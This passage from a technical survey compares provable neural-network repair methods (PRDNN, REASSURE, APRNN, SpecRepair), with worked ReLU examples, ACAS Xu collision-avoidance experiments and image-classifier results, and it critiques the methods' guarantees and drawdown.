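The repair depends on how the size of the change is measured. If the solver minimised the largest single change instead, it would set both b and c to 0.68. The largest change would fall from 1.133 to 0.68, but the total would rise to 1.96.

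For a real network, PRDNN computes how fast each output changes with each weight in the chosen layer. These rates form a matrix Jₓ for each listed input x, and the repaired output is exactly

N(x) + JₓΔ,

where Δ is the list of weight changes. Every requirement on an output becomes a linear constraint on Δ. The program has one unknown per weight in the layer, and a solver can handle it in polynomial time, even when the layer is a hidden one.

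### The price of a separate pattern

The new weights work only in the decoupled network. In an ordinary network, y = −ReLU(1.6x) + ReLU(2.133x − 1), the second unit would already switch on at about x = 0.47, and the output at x = 0.5 would be −0.733, which is too high. The developer must therefore keep the original weights to determine the activation pattern and run both copies, at least from the repaired layer onwards. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the extra computation as small. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) later showed how to repair regions without this change of architecture.

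*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, the paper that introduced REASSURE, criticises PRDNN because decoupling can make the output discontinuous. This happens in the worked example. After the repair, the output is −1.6x for x from 0 to 1 and about 0.533x − 1 above 1, so it jumps from −1.6 to about −0.467 at x = 1. The jump occurs because the second unit still switches on at x = 1, but its sum there is now 1.133 instead of zero. No ordinary ReLU network can reproduce this function exactly, since ReLU networks are continuous.

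The same paper also criticises PRDNN for making global changes. In the example, the output at x = 10 rises from −1 to about 4.33, although both listed points are far away. The linear program minimises the change in the weights, but this does not usefully limit how much the output changes at distant inputs. Adding constraints at other points could keep the output from changing there, but someone would have to choose those points.

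Freezing the activation pattern can also rule out repairs that an ordinary network allows. At x = −1, both units of the two-unit network are off, so the output is 0 regardless of the hidden weights in the value copy. If the required output is −0.5, the linear program for that layer has no solution. In the ordinary network, however, changing the first unit's weight from 1 to −0.5 would switch the unit on and give −0.5. When PRDNN reports that no repair exists, it proves only that no change to the chosen layer of the decoupled network would work.

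### From regions to corners

The frozen pattern is most useful when the specification covers a region, because the linear pieces of a decoupled network stay where they were during repair. PRDNN can list them once, before the repair, and rely on the list afterwards. An ordinary repair of a hidden layer can move the boundaries between pieces, which would make the list out of date.

Within one piece, the output is a linear function of the input. If the piece has flat sides and the acceptable outputs are those that satisfy a set of linear constraints, checking the finitely many corners is enough to cover the infinitely many inputs in the piece. This is because every other point in the piece is a weighted average of the corners, its output is the same weighted average of their outputs, and a weighted average of acceptable outputs is acceptable.

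In the first section's example, the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The bend at x = 1 divides this interval into two pieces with four corners in all. The point x = 1 appears twice because the output may jump there, so each piece must satisfy the property at that point.

| Corner | Output after the changes a, b and c |
|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5a |
| x = 1, as the end of the left piece | −1 − a |
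| x = 1, as the start of the right piece | −1 − a + b + c |
| x = 1.5 | −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c |

The corner at x = 0.5 requires a to be at least −0.2, and the left piece's corner at x = 1 requires it to be at most −0.2, so a must be −0.2. With b = c = 0, the four outputs are −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, all acceptable. Sotoudeh and Thakur find the same repair, which changes one weight from 1 to 0.8 and happens to leave no jump. For these inputs, it computes the same function as the first section's point repair with p = 0.2. The corner constraints would have excluded that section's faulty repair with p = 0.3, which was wrong at x = 0.5.

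### Why the method stopped at two dimensions

Finding all the corners that the linear program needs is difficult. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes the tool that finds them for lines and flat, two-dimensional regions. The tool starts with a polygon of inputs and goes through the network layer by layer. If a unit's sum is positive at one corner of the polygon and negative at another, the unit switches somewhere in between, and SyReNN cuts the polygon along the line where the sum is zero. The sum varies linearly along each edge, so the cut is easy to locate. For example, if the sum goes from 3 at one end of an edge to −1 at the other, the cut crosses the edge three quarters of the way along. The tool keeps cutting until no unit switches inside any polygon.

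Sotoudeh and Thakur applied SyReNN to ACAS Xu by varying the intruder's position while fixing both speeds and the intruder's heading. Each of eight such slices contained between 30,769 and 38,965 linear pieces, which SyReNN listed in 10 to 13 seconds. The resulting maps show exactly where the advice changes. In one case study, they used a map to find pockets of strong-turn advice inside areas of weak-turn advice, then patched the network to remove the pockets.

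In two dimensions, an ordered list of corners is enough to describe a polygon, because each pair of neighbours forms an edge. In higher dimensions, the tool would also have to track which corners belong to which faces, and which faces meet. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this and found it took too much computation.

The number of pieces is a further obstacle. According to theoretical results that Sotoudeh and Thakur cite, it should grow no faster than about mⁿ for a network with m units and a region with n dimensions. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so m² is 90,000 and m⁵ is about 2.4 trillion. These figures are only a rough guide to how much harder the full five-dimensional region is than a two-dimensional slice. For images, the corners alone are too many, since a robustness box around one MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them even if the network is linear throughout the box.

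The guarantee also depends on computing the corners accurately. SyReNN uses floating-point arithmetic, so it may misplace them slightly. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using exact fractions or a second pass at higher precision for users who need certainty.

### Misclassified photographs

The largest network in PRDNN's three experiments was the image classifier SqueezeNet. Sotoudeh and Thakur restricted it to nine classes, on which it was 93.6% accurate. They then collected 752 natural adversarial examples from those classes. These are unaltered photographs that modern classifiers often get wrong, such as one of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet labelled a sea lion with 99% confidence. The network classified only 18.6% of the 752 photographs correctly.

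PRDNN repaired each of ten layers separately, using from 100 to all 752 photographs. The baseline fine-tuned all the weights, with two batch sizes, until the network classified every listed photograph correctly. The table shows the accuracy lost on about 500 ordinary validation images, in percentage points.

| Photographs repaired | PRDNN, best layer | PRDNN, worst layer | Fine-tuning, two settings |
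|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 and 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 13.8 and 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 15.4 and 13.4 |

When the repair covered all 752 photographs, PRDNN and fine-tuning both classified every one correctly, but the best PRDNN repair had a drawdown of 5.3 points, compared with 13.4 to 15.4 for fine-tuning.

The choice of layer mattered more than the choice between PRDNN and fine-tuning. PRDNN's repairs of its worst layer are also provably minimal for that layer, yet the repair with 752 photographs lowered accuracy by 58.8 points. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer by its accuracy loss on the same validation images used to report the results, which favours PRDNN somewhat. A developer without labelled images could not choose a layer this way, but could rely on their observation that repairing later layers consistently did less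 damage.

Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes, while fine-tuning took between 82 and 153 minutes. But trying all ten layers in turn would take more than four hours, or 86 minutes with enough computers to try them at once. PRDNN found a repair for seven of the ten layers, proved that two others had no repair, and ran out of time on the remaining one.

A gentler form of fine-tuning, which changed one layer and stopped early, lost no accuracy on the validation images but corrected very little. With 752 photographs, its accuracy on them was at most 19.4%, hardly better than before.

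### Digits in fog

The second experiment used only one-dimensional regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the digit classifier from the first section, which got only about a fifth of foggy images right. For each training digit, they drew a straight line through the 784-dimensional input space from the clean image to its foggy version. Each point on the line is a blend of the two images, with a different amount of fog. The specification required the network to give every blend the same label as the clean image.

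One hundred such lines produced 16,024 corners, or about 80 linear pieces per line, and SyReNN found them all in one second. PRDNN then repaired either the second or the third of the network's three layers, but not the first, because its connections to 784 pixels give it too many weights for the linear program. The table gives changes in accuracy on 10,000 test images, in percentage points.

| Method | 10 lines: lost on clean images | 10 lines: gained on foggy images | 100 lines: lost on clean images | 100 lines: gained on foggy images |
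|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, layer 2 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| PRDNN, layer 3 | 5.7 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 |

PRDNN did better with few lines. With 100 lines, the better fine-tuning setting generalised much better, reaching 79.5% accuracy on foggy images compared with 65.5% for the best PRDNN repair. It also lost less accuracy on clean images than PRDNN's repair of layer 3, and only 0.8 points more than the repair of layer 2. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that fine-tuning generalises only slightly better and has higher drawdown, which understates how well this setting did.

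But fine-tuning was much less predictable. With 50 lines and the higher learning rate, it had not finished after half an hour and left the network near chance accuracy. PRDNN has no learning rate to choose. Its repair of layer 3 took 18 seconds for 100 lines. Its repair of layer 2 took 11 minutes, almost all of it in the linear-programming solver.

PRDNN also proved that the repaired network correctly labels every blend on the chosen lines, whereas fine-tuning used only samples from them. The proof does not cover a different fog pattern on the same digit, or a blend with one pixel changed, since changing a pixel moves the image off the line.

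### Ten slices of property 8

The third experiment addressed property 8, a written safety rule that the ACAS Xu network N2,9 violates. PRDNN could not handle this property directly because its input region has five dimensions and the rule allows either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", a choice that a linear program cannot express.

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore replaced the region with ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations. They also made the rule stricter by requiring, at each corner, whichever of the two permitted advisories the original network had preferred. The slices had more than 150,000 corners in total, and PRDNN repaired them in 21.2 seconds, of which the solver took 7. Only the output layer could be repaired this way. PRDNN proved that no change to any other layer would satisfy the stricter rule, although a different choice between the two advisories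 might have made a repair possible.

The stricter rule guarantees property 8 at the corners of a linear piece, but guarantees it inside the piece only if all the corners have the same required advisory. Suppose "clear of conflict", "weak left" and "strong left" score 0, 0.4 and 0.1 at one corner, and 0.4, 0 and 0.1 at another. The lowest score wins, so both corners obey the rule. Halfway between them, the scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network advises a forbidden strong left turn. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe choosing the advisory corner by corner and mention no safeguard against this case. Requiring the same advisory throughout each piece would restore the proof, but might leave the linear program without a solution.

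To test the repair beyond the ten slices, they collected 5,466 other counterexamples to property 8 and 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly.

| Method | Correct inputs that became wrong | Counterexamples that remained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 0 | 290 | 21.2 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 650 | 216 | 78 minutes, unfinished |
| Gentler fine-tuning, either of the last two layers | under 1% | 0 | under 3 seconds |

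PRDNN generalised well, correcting almost 95% of the counterexamples without damaging any of the correct inputs. But 290 counterexamples remained, so the repaired network still violates property 8. The proof could not have ruled them out, because it covered only ten flat slices of a five-dimensional region. These slices have no volume, so a randomly chosen encounter would almost never lie on one. nRepair had already repaired the full region for this property.

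The gentler fine-tuning did better than PRDNN on the other counterexamples, but worse on the slices. The original network was wrong on only three points in a random sample from the slices, with as many points sampled as there were corners. It was wrong on between 10 and 50 points after the gentler fine-tuning, and on 181 after full fine-tuning. These faults are so small that a method guided by samples can easily miss them or create new ones.

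The absence of drawdown is reassuring, but it covers only the inputs that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested. The new output weights apply to every encounter, including those outside property 8. Katz and colleagues had proved that the original N2,9 never prefers "clear of conflict" when an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead is flying towards the aircraft at high speed, but Sotoudeh and Thakur do not report checking whether the repaired network still has this property. A developer could check it with a standard verifier, because repairing the output layer leaves every hidden unit's on/off state unchanged and needs no second copy of the network.

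## REASSURE and APRNN: adding a patch or keeping the architecture

PRDNN needs a second copy of the weights to determine which units are on, and its change to one layer affects every input. Two later methods each removed one of these drawbacks. REASSURE, from Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li's 2022 paper *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, confines the change to a small part of the input space, but every repair makes the network larger. APRNN (Tao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the network's size and shape, but its new weights can alter the output for any input.

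A one-input network from Tao and colleagues can illustrate both methods:

y = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5.

For inputs from −2 to 4, the graph falls to −0.5 at x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 2 and then stays flat. It has three linear regions, which are the sets of inputs that share an activation pattern.

### A patch that fades out

Suppose the output at x = 2.5 must be at most 0.4. REASSURE runs the network on this input and uses the activation pattern to find the linear region containing it, which runs from 2 to 4. The network is linear there, so adding a linear function p can turn it into any other linear function. REASSURE looks for a p that makes the whole region meet the requirement while keeping the largest change in the output as small as possible. Here p = −0.1, which lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.4 throughout the region.

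This p is the patch network. Adding it everywhere would also change the outputs to the left of x = 2, so a support network switches it off there. For the condition x ≥ 2, the support network is

g(x) = ReLU(γ(x − 2) + 1) − ReLU(γ(x − 2)).

It equals 1 for x ≥ 2 and 0 for x ≤ 2 − 1/γ, with a straight slope in between. The developer can make the slope steeper by raising γ. The repaired network adds

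h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

to the original output, where K is at least as large as p ever gets in either direction. When g = 1, the two terms reduce to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. When g = 0, both terms are zero. With γ = 10 and K = 0.1, the correction is the full −0.1 at x = 2, half of that at x = 1.95, and nothing at x = 1.9. The output therefore has no jump, unlike PRDNN's.

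A linear region in a real network has many sides, because each hidden unit contributes one inequality. The support network computes one g for each of the n inequalities and combines them as ReLU(sum of the g's − n + 1). The result is 1 when every inequality holds and 0 when any fails by a clear margin.

Fu and Li prove that this construction is sound, complete, minimal and local. Soundness means that the repaired network is correct on the faulty input. Completeness means that REASSURE finds a patch for any faulty input, which holds because a linear patch can always replace the output on one region with a constant acceptable value. Minimality means that no other repair that is linear on the region has a smaller maximum change in output. Locality means that outputs can change only in the region and in the thin strip where the patch fades out.

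REASSURE's patches make the network larger. Each patch needs weights from every input to every output, and each support network needs weights from every input for every hidden unit. Tao and colleagues calculate that repairing one linear region of a digit classifier with 89,610 parameters adds 164,851 more. When they repaired 500 regions of a deeper classifier, it grew from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million, and classifying a single image then took a minute and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

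### Correct ends and a wrong middle

APRNN can repair a network over a whole polytope, a flat-sided region such as an interval, a triangle or a box, described by a list of its corners. Suppose the example network must output between −0.1 and 0.1 for every x from −1.5 to −0.5, and between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. It breaks both requirements because it outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and 0.5 at x = 3.

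Repairing the four endpoints does not guarantee that the points between them are repaired. Tao and colleagues show a network with new weights that gives acceptable outputs of 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3. But its graph still bends at x = 2, where the output is 0.532, so every point between about 1.64 and 3 violates the requirement. The graph has no bend between −1.5 and −0.5, so the outputs there lie between those at the endpoints and meet the requirement.

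APRNN therefore removes the bends before it repairs the corners. It picks a reference point for each polytope and notes which units are on there. It then requires every unit to be in the same state at every corner. For the interval from 1.5 to 3, the unit that causes the bend must be off at both ends. If its weight is w and its constant is b, the constraints are

1.5w + b ≤ 0 and 3w + b ≤ 0.

These constraints at the corners also cover the interior, because the unit's sum at any interior point is a weighted average of its sums at the corners. Once all the units in a layer keep their states, the layer's output is linear over the polytope and the same argument applies to the next layer.

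The original values, w = 1 and b = −2, fail the constraint at x = 3. The solver changes them to 0.75 and −2.25, which moves the bend to x = 3. Turning this unit off would alone raise the output at x = 3 to 1. The solver minimises the change in the outputs at the corners as well as the change in the weights, so it also lowers the weight inside ReLU(0.5x) to about 0.333, which brings the output back to 0.5.

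The network is now linear on both intervals, and a further linear program can enforce the specification. Changing only the output layer, it gives the final network

y = 0.2·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(0.75x − 2.25) + 0.6·ReLU(0.333x) − 0.2.

The outputs at the four corners are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the output is correct at every point between them too. The new weights also raise the output at x = 0, which neither requirement covers, from −0.5 to −0.2.

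In a deep network, each program may change the weights of only one layer, along with the constants in that layer and all later ones. Changing the weights of two layers at once would create products of unknowns, as in PRDNN. APRNN instead solves a series of programs that make the network linear on each input region, a few layers at a time, and then one that imposes the specification. The procedure takes polynomial time in the size of the network and the number of corners.

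### When the linear program has no solution

APRNN's constraints are sufficient for meeting the specification, but not necessary. They rule out a network that is not linear across a specified input region, even if it meets the specification. If the constraints have no solution, the developer learns only that this choice of activation states and layers failed.

In an example from Tao and colleagues, a network must output at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three points lie in the same linear region. If the repair keeps them there, the output at x = 3 is the average of the outputs at the other two points, so it is at most 0.45, below the required 0.5.

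A repair nevertheless exists in the same architecture:

y = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(0.4x − 1.2) + ReLU(0.2x) − 0.1.

This gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 at the three points, because the bend is now at x = 3. PRDNN cannot find this repair, since it freezes the original activation pattern. APRNN cannot find it either if it takes each point as its own reference. But if the developer uses 1.5 as the reference for the first point, APRNN requires the bending unit to be off at 2.5 and on at the other two, and finds the repair.

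Choosing the references well is therefore part of the problem. Each choice leads to linear programs that a solver can handle quickly, but the number of possible combinations of unit states grows exponentially. The hardness of repair that Goldberger and colleagues established thus reappears in the choice of references.

### Is REASSURE sound?

Tao and colleagues use the same three points to argue that REASSURE is neither sound nor complete. All three tools are incomplete in general, as they acknowledge, but complete for a single point. The charge of unsoundness is more serious. They say that when requirements conflict within one linear region, REASSURE's program does not detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure.

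Working through the example supports their main point, but only one of the three inputs they describe as faulty is faulty. The original output is 0.5 at each, which violates the requirement only at x = 2.5. REASSURE's patch for that input subtracts 0.1 across the whole region from 2 to 4. This corrects x = 2.5, as the theorem guarantees, but also lowers the output at x = 3 from 0.5 to 0.4. The output there must be at least 0.5, so the repaired network still violates the specification as a whole.

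The example is consistent with a guarantee about one faulty input, but it shows that the guarantee cannot be extended to a list of inputs with different requirements. The conflict arises partly because the patch applies to the full linear region. A support network for the interval from 2.4 to 2.6, with γ = 10, would correct x = 2.5 and leave the outputs at 3 and 3.5 unchanged. However, the repair would then cover fewer unlisted inputs, and covering unlisted inputs is the only kind of generalisation REASSURE offers.

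Two further objections are that REASSURE's patches can interfere with each other when it repairs polytopes. If two polytopes with different requirements overlap the same faulty linear region, REASSURE adds two patches there, and each disrupts the other's correction. If two neighbouring regions have different requirements, each patch extends into the other region before fading out, so the output in a strip along their border mixes both corrections and may meet neither requirement. Raising γ narrows the strip but never removes it.

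For a list of points, a developer can catch any such failure by running the repaired network on every listed input. Two listed photographs are also unlikely to share a linear region in an image classifier. The problem matters more for a controller, where one region may contain situations that call for different actions. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) compared REASSURE with its own repair method on such controllers. REASSURE satisfied the constraints in the repaired linear regions, but the controller performed much worse there, and the repair introduced 500 times as many faulty samples as the paper's method did. The paper also reports that REASSURE could not handle conditional constraints. These results come from a paper proposing a competing method, but they are consistent with the objection that one linear patch may have to serve incompatible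 purposes.

Fu and Li do not seem to have published a reply or a corrected version. They last revised their paper in July 2022, before the criticism appeared. In the abstract of a doctoral thesis, *Neural network editing*, Fu (2024) restates that the patch provably corrects the faulty input. The counterexample does not refute this narrower claim. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* repeats that REASSURE is unsound and incomplete, but it cites APRNN's argument and shares two authors with the APRNN paper, so it adds no independent evidence.

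The next repair method from Fu and Li's group, *REGLO*, no longer used patches. It repairs global robustness, which requires that no permitted disturbance to any input in a given region changes the output by more than ε. Fu, Wang and colleagues prove that a violation can occur only near an input where the output changes steeply. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each linear region, so a solver can list the regions that are too steep. REGLO then changes only the last layer's weights, which preserves the architecture and the boundaries of the linear regions. The paper's survey of earlier repair methods describes REASSURE without mentioning the dispute.

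### Foggy digits and photographs

Fu and Li tested REASSURE on MNIST digits, a simplified collision-avoidance system called HCAS, and ImageNet photographs. They report that it beat existing methods at keeping changes local and limiting side effects. Tao and colleagues confirmed that REASSURE had no side effects, but found that its repairs did not help on similar inputs.

They repaired three digit classifiers on 100 foggy images and measured generalisation on 9,000 others. The table gives the accuracy lost on clean test images and the accuracy gained on the other foggy images, both in percentage points. Each network's name gives its number of layers and the number of units in each hidden layer.

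| Network | APRNN: lost, gained, time | PRDNN: lost, gained, time | REASSURE: lost, gained, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 1.28, 31.53, 5 s | 2.13, 23.34, 187 s | 0, 0, 490 s |
| 9 × 100 | 2.72, 19.13, 92 s | 9.55, 9.18, 11 s | 0, 0, 1,503 s |
| 9 × 200 | 1.38, 24.69, 372 s | 3.92, 6.55, 15 s | 0, 0, 15,356 s |

REASSURE's losses and gains were both zero because a patch covers only one linear region. In a network with hundreds of units and 784 inputs, another foggy image will almost never fall inside that region. Tao and colleagues also tried a lookup table that stores the right answer for each listed image. Its losses and gains were also zero, and it took less than a second to build. Unlike the table, REASSURE's proof extends to the rest of the linear region, but the extra inputs made no difference in this test.

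The comparison between APRNN and PRDNN is fairest for the 9 × 100 network, where both tools started from the same layer. On that network, APRNN lost less than a third as much accuracy as PRDNN and gained about twice as much, but it took longer. The tools repaired different layers in the other two networks, and the choice of layer was decisive in PRDNN's own experiments.

APRNN's largest repairs were to two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet152 with 60.2 million parameters and VGG19 with 143.7 million. Each of the four repairs covered 50 misclassified photographs, either natural adversarial examples or images with added fog. PRDNN ran out of memory on all four.

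| Network and photographs | Time | Accuracy lost (points) | Gained on other fog levels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, natural adversarial | 49 minutes | 1.33 | not measured |
| VGG19, natural adversarial | 61 minutes | 0.72 | not measured |
| ResNet152, fog | 44 minutes | 1.32 | 19 |
| VGG19, fog | 32 minutes | 0.02 | 23 |

These networks are far larger than any the provable methods discussed so far had repaired with a full proof, but the repairs cover only individual points. The generalisation test also uses the same 50 photographs with more or less fog, so it is easier than a test on new photographs.

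For a region repair, Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 that the 9 × 100 network misclassified, and rotated each to seven angles from −30 to 30 degrees. Each image's seven versions are the corners of a polytope, and the repaired network had to label every weighted average of them as an 8. APRNN took 59 seconds to produce a repair that guarantees this. REASSURE did not finish within a day, even on an easier version made of two-dimensional samples.

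The repair generalised very well by the paper's measure. Accuracy on the same images at intermediate angles rose from 35.77% to 99.3%, and accuracy on other rotated foggy 8s rose from 36.53% to 97.51%. Accuracy on clean digits improved slightly. But a blend of two rotated images differs from an image rotated halfway, so the proof doesn't cover the intermediate angles. Both foggy test sets contain only 8s, so a network that had learned to call every foggy digit an 8 would score just as well on them, and testing on clean images would not detect this.

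APRNN also works with some curved activation functions. Hardswish, for example, is curved between −3 and 3 but straight outside that range, so APRNN constrains each unit's sum to lie outside it. This changes the network drastically, and repairing 100 foggy digits lowered accuracy by 25 points with Hardswish and 42 points with GELU, a function common in language models.

### Five rules for one ACAS Xu network

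Like PRDNN, APRNN was tested on N2,9, the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8. Tao and colleagues took the five properties that apply to this network (1, 2, 3, 4 and 8) and ran two repairs.

The smaller repair covered 24 five-dimensional boxes that contained violations. It required the network to obey the properties and to give the same advisory throughout each box. The second condition fixes the problem in PRDNN's treatment of property 8, where different corners of one piece could have different required advisories. The repair took 56 seconds and also corrected all 169,625 violations collected outside the boxes. PRDNN used 1,368 sample points and took 848 seconds. It corrected 92.58% of the violations outside the boxes and left some inside them.

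However, APRNN's repair introduced new violations. Of about 284 million sampled inputs on which the original network had obeyed the properties, 0.60% (about 1.7 million) violated them after the repair, compared with 0.45% after PRDNN's repair. This could happen even though the proof for APRNN's repair was correct, because the proof applied only to the 24 boxes.

The larger repair removed this problem by covering the properties' entire input regions. Tao and colleagues divided these regions into boxes and each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional equivalent of triangles, for a total of 27,600 simplices. APRNN repaired the network in 102 seconds, without extra copies of the network or a search for counterexamples. The repaired network provably satisfies all five properties everywhere they apply, whereas PRDNN had covered only ten flat slices of one property's region.

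Tao and colleagues do not report drawdown for this repair, so it is unknown how much useful behaviour the network lost. The five properties are weak enough that a network could satisfy all of them by always advising a weak left turn. The repair probably also smoothed away much of the detail in the original advice, some of which may have been correct. APRNN makes the network linear on every simplex, so the repaired network has at most 27,600 linear pieces over all these regions, while Sotoudeh and Thakur counted more than 30,000 in a single two-dimensional slice of an ACAS Xu network. Comparing the two networks' advice on sampled encounters, as other studies did, would show how much was lost.

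### The cost of corners

APRNN adds constraints for each corner of the region being repaired, and its running time is polynomial in the number of corners. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so the running time for a box is exponential in d. APRNN suits ACAS Xu well because the input has only five dimensions, so a box has 32 corners and a simplex has six.

Tao and colleagues tested APRNN on the 3 × 100 digit classifier. They let d pixels of a foggy image vary by up to 0.1 and required the label to stay correct. With 16 pixels, the box of allowed images has 65,536 corners, and the repair took 13,193 seconds (about three hours and 40 minutes). In a second test, they divided all the pixels into d groups and let each group brighten or darken together. APRNN reached 14 groups, or 16,384 corners, in just over five hours. Drawdown stayed below 1 point in both tests, so time was the limiting factor.

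Like PRDNN, APRNN therefore cannot handle a robustness box around a whole MNIST image, because the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. It can handle the polytopes of rotated 8s, which lie in the same 784-dimensional space but have only seven corners each. So APRNN works for image regions that the developer can describe as blends of a few examples, but not for regions where each pixel varies independently.

The same box can be described by its sides with 1,568 inequalities, a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Tao and colleagues named repair from such a description as an open problem. Two of them addressed it the following year in PREPARED, which replaces the list of corners with bounds that hold over the whole region.

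## SpecRepair: retraining on counterexamples until a verifier agrees

SpecRepair repairs a network with ordinary training, whereas APRNN constrains every corner of a region. It searches for inputs that break the rule, resumes training with a penalty on those inputs, and calls a verifier once the search finds no more violations. This works for any trainable network and any rule built from comparisons of outputs. But both the search and the training are heuristic, so a run may end without a proof.

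### A function that is negative exactly on violations

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues turn a rule into a satisfaction function f, which is negative exactly when the network's output breaks the rule. The comparison "s ≤ t" becomes t − s, and larger rules combine such values:

- "P and Q" becomes the smaller of the two values;
- "P or Q" becomes the larger.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Write c for its score and wl, wr, sl and sr for the scores of the weak and strong turns. At least one turn must score as high as c, so

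f = max(wl, wr, sl, sr) − c.

Suppose the network gives c = 0.5, wl = 0.2, wr = 0.1, sl = 0.4 and sr = 0.3. Then f = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the network violates the property. Lowering c by 0.1 or raising sl by 0.1 makes f zero. Neither change affects the advisory, which is a weak right turn because wr is the lowest score. A repair for property 2 can therefore succeed without changing any advisory.

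Property 8 requires either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" to have the lowest score. Its function simplifies to

f = min(wr, sl, sr) − min(c, wl).

The scores used earlier to illustrate DL2 (c = 0.4, wl = 0.3, wr = 0.6, sl = 0.1 and sr = 0.7) give f = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. DL2 multiplies the losses of the two alternatives and gets 0.08. Taking the larger value instead of multiplying keeps f on the scale of the scores.

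To find a counterexample, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues minimise f over the rule's input region with a general-purpose global optimiser, which only needs to run the network and compute f. They tried three optimisers on property 2 with all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Differential evolution was the fastest, but they chose SHGO because it found the most severe violations and ran the network relatively few times. They let the search continue to the minimum instead of stopping at the first negative value because, in their experiments, severe counterexamples led to more successful repairs. The optimiser can still miss a violation, so a verifier makes the final check.

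### A penalty that doubles

Retraining starts from the existing weights and minimises

ordinary training loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f(xᵢ)),

where x₁, x₂, ... are the counterexamples and f(xᵢ) is the satisfaction function at the network's output for xᵢ. A counterexample adds to the loss only while the network still gets it wrong. Each weight μᵢ starts at 1. After a round of training, SpecRepair doubles the weight of every counterexample that persists and trains again. The ordinary loss, computed on the original training data, is there to preserve accuracy.

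The two-unit network from the first section, y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), shows the effect of doubling. Its output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5, so f = min(y + 0.8, −0.4 − y). The lowest value is −0.2, which occurs everywhere from x = 1 to x = 1.5. Suppose the search returns x = 1 and training may change only the first output weight, from −1 to −1 + p. Suppose also that the ordinary loss grows as 5p². Training then minimises

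5p² + μ · max(0, 0.2 − p).

With μ = 1, the minimum is at p = 0.1 and the output at x = 1 is −0.9, which is still too low. With μ = 2, the minimum moves to p = 0.2 and the output rises to −0.8, which is acceptable. This change happens to repair the whole interval.

If the search had returned x = 1.5 instead, the output there would have been −1 + 1.5p, and training would have stopped at p = 0.133. The output at x = 1 would then be about −0.867, a new counterexample for the next round. SpecRepair repeats the search and retraining until the search finds no more counterexamples. The verifier, ERAN, then checks the whole region. If it finds a counterexample that the search missed, the loop resumes, up to a fixed number of steps.

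Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that the verifier typically runs only once. That matters little on their digit classifier, where the median repair took 164 seconds, nearly all of it spent on retraining, and verification took less than one second.

### Four methods on ACAS Xu

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with nRepair, DL2 and minimal modification on 36 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of three hours each. They checked every repaired network with ERAN, including those from DL2, which does not produce proofs itself. DL2 got five attempts per problem with different settings, and its time in the table is the total for all five.

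| | SpecRepair | nRepair | DL2 | Minimal modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired and proved | 28 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| Repair failed | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Verifier returned "unknown" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of time | 6 | 6 | 0 | 35 |
| Median accuracy | 99.5% | 87.6% | 93.4% | – |
| Median error in the scores | 0.1 | 1,996 | 6.03 | – |
| Median time | 573 seconds | 10 seconds | 10,841 seconds | 10,832 seconds |

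The outcomes for minimal modification add up to 35, and the paper's captions also give 35 problems, although its text says 36.

SpecRepair came second to nRepair in the number of repairs and took more than fifty times as long. The paper's claims that SpecRepair is more efficient than nRepair and more successful than comparable methods therefore do not hold for this test. However, of the 33 problems that concern property 2, SpecRepair failed on five and nRepair failed on four others. Each tool solved all the problems the other failed on, so using both would have repaired every network for that property.

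Neither tool produced a proven repair for the other three problems, which were property 7, property 8, and a combination of properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 on the network N2,9. SpecRepair ended with "unknown" on property 7 and ran out of time on the other two. nRepair ended with "unknown" on property 8, although Dong and colleagues had reported a proof for every piece of that region. All 28 of SpecRepair's safety repairs therefore concern a rule that Katz and colleagues had already judged acceptable to break.

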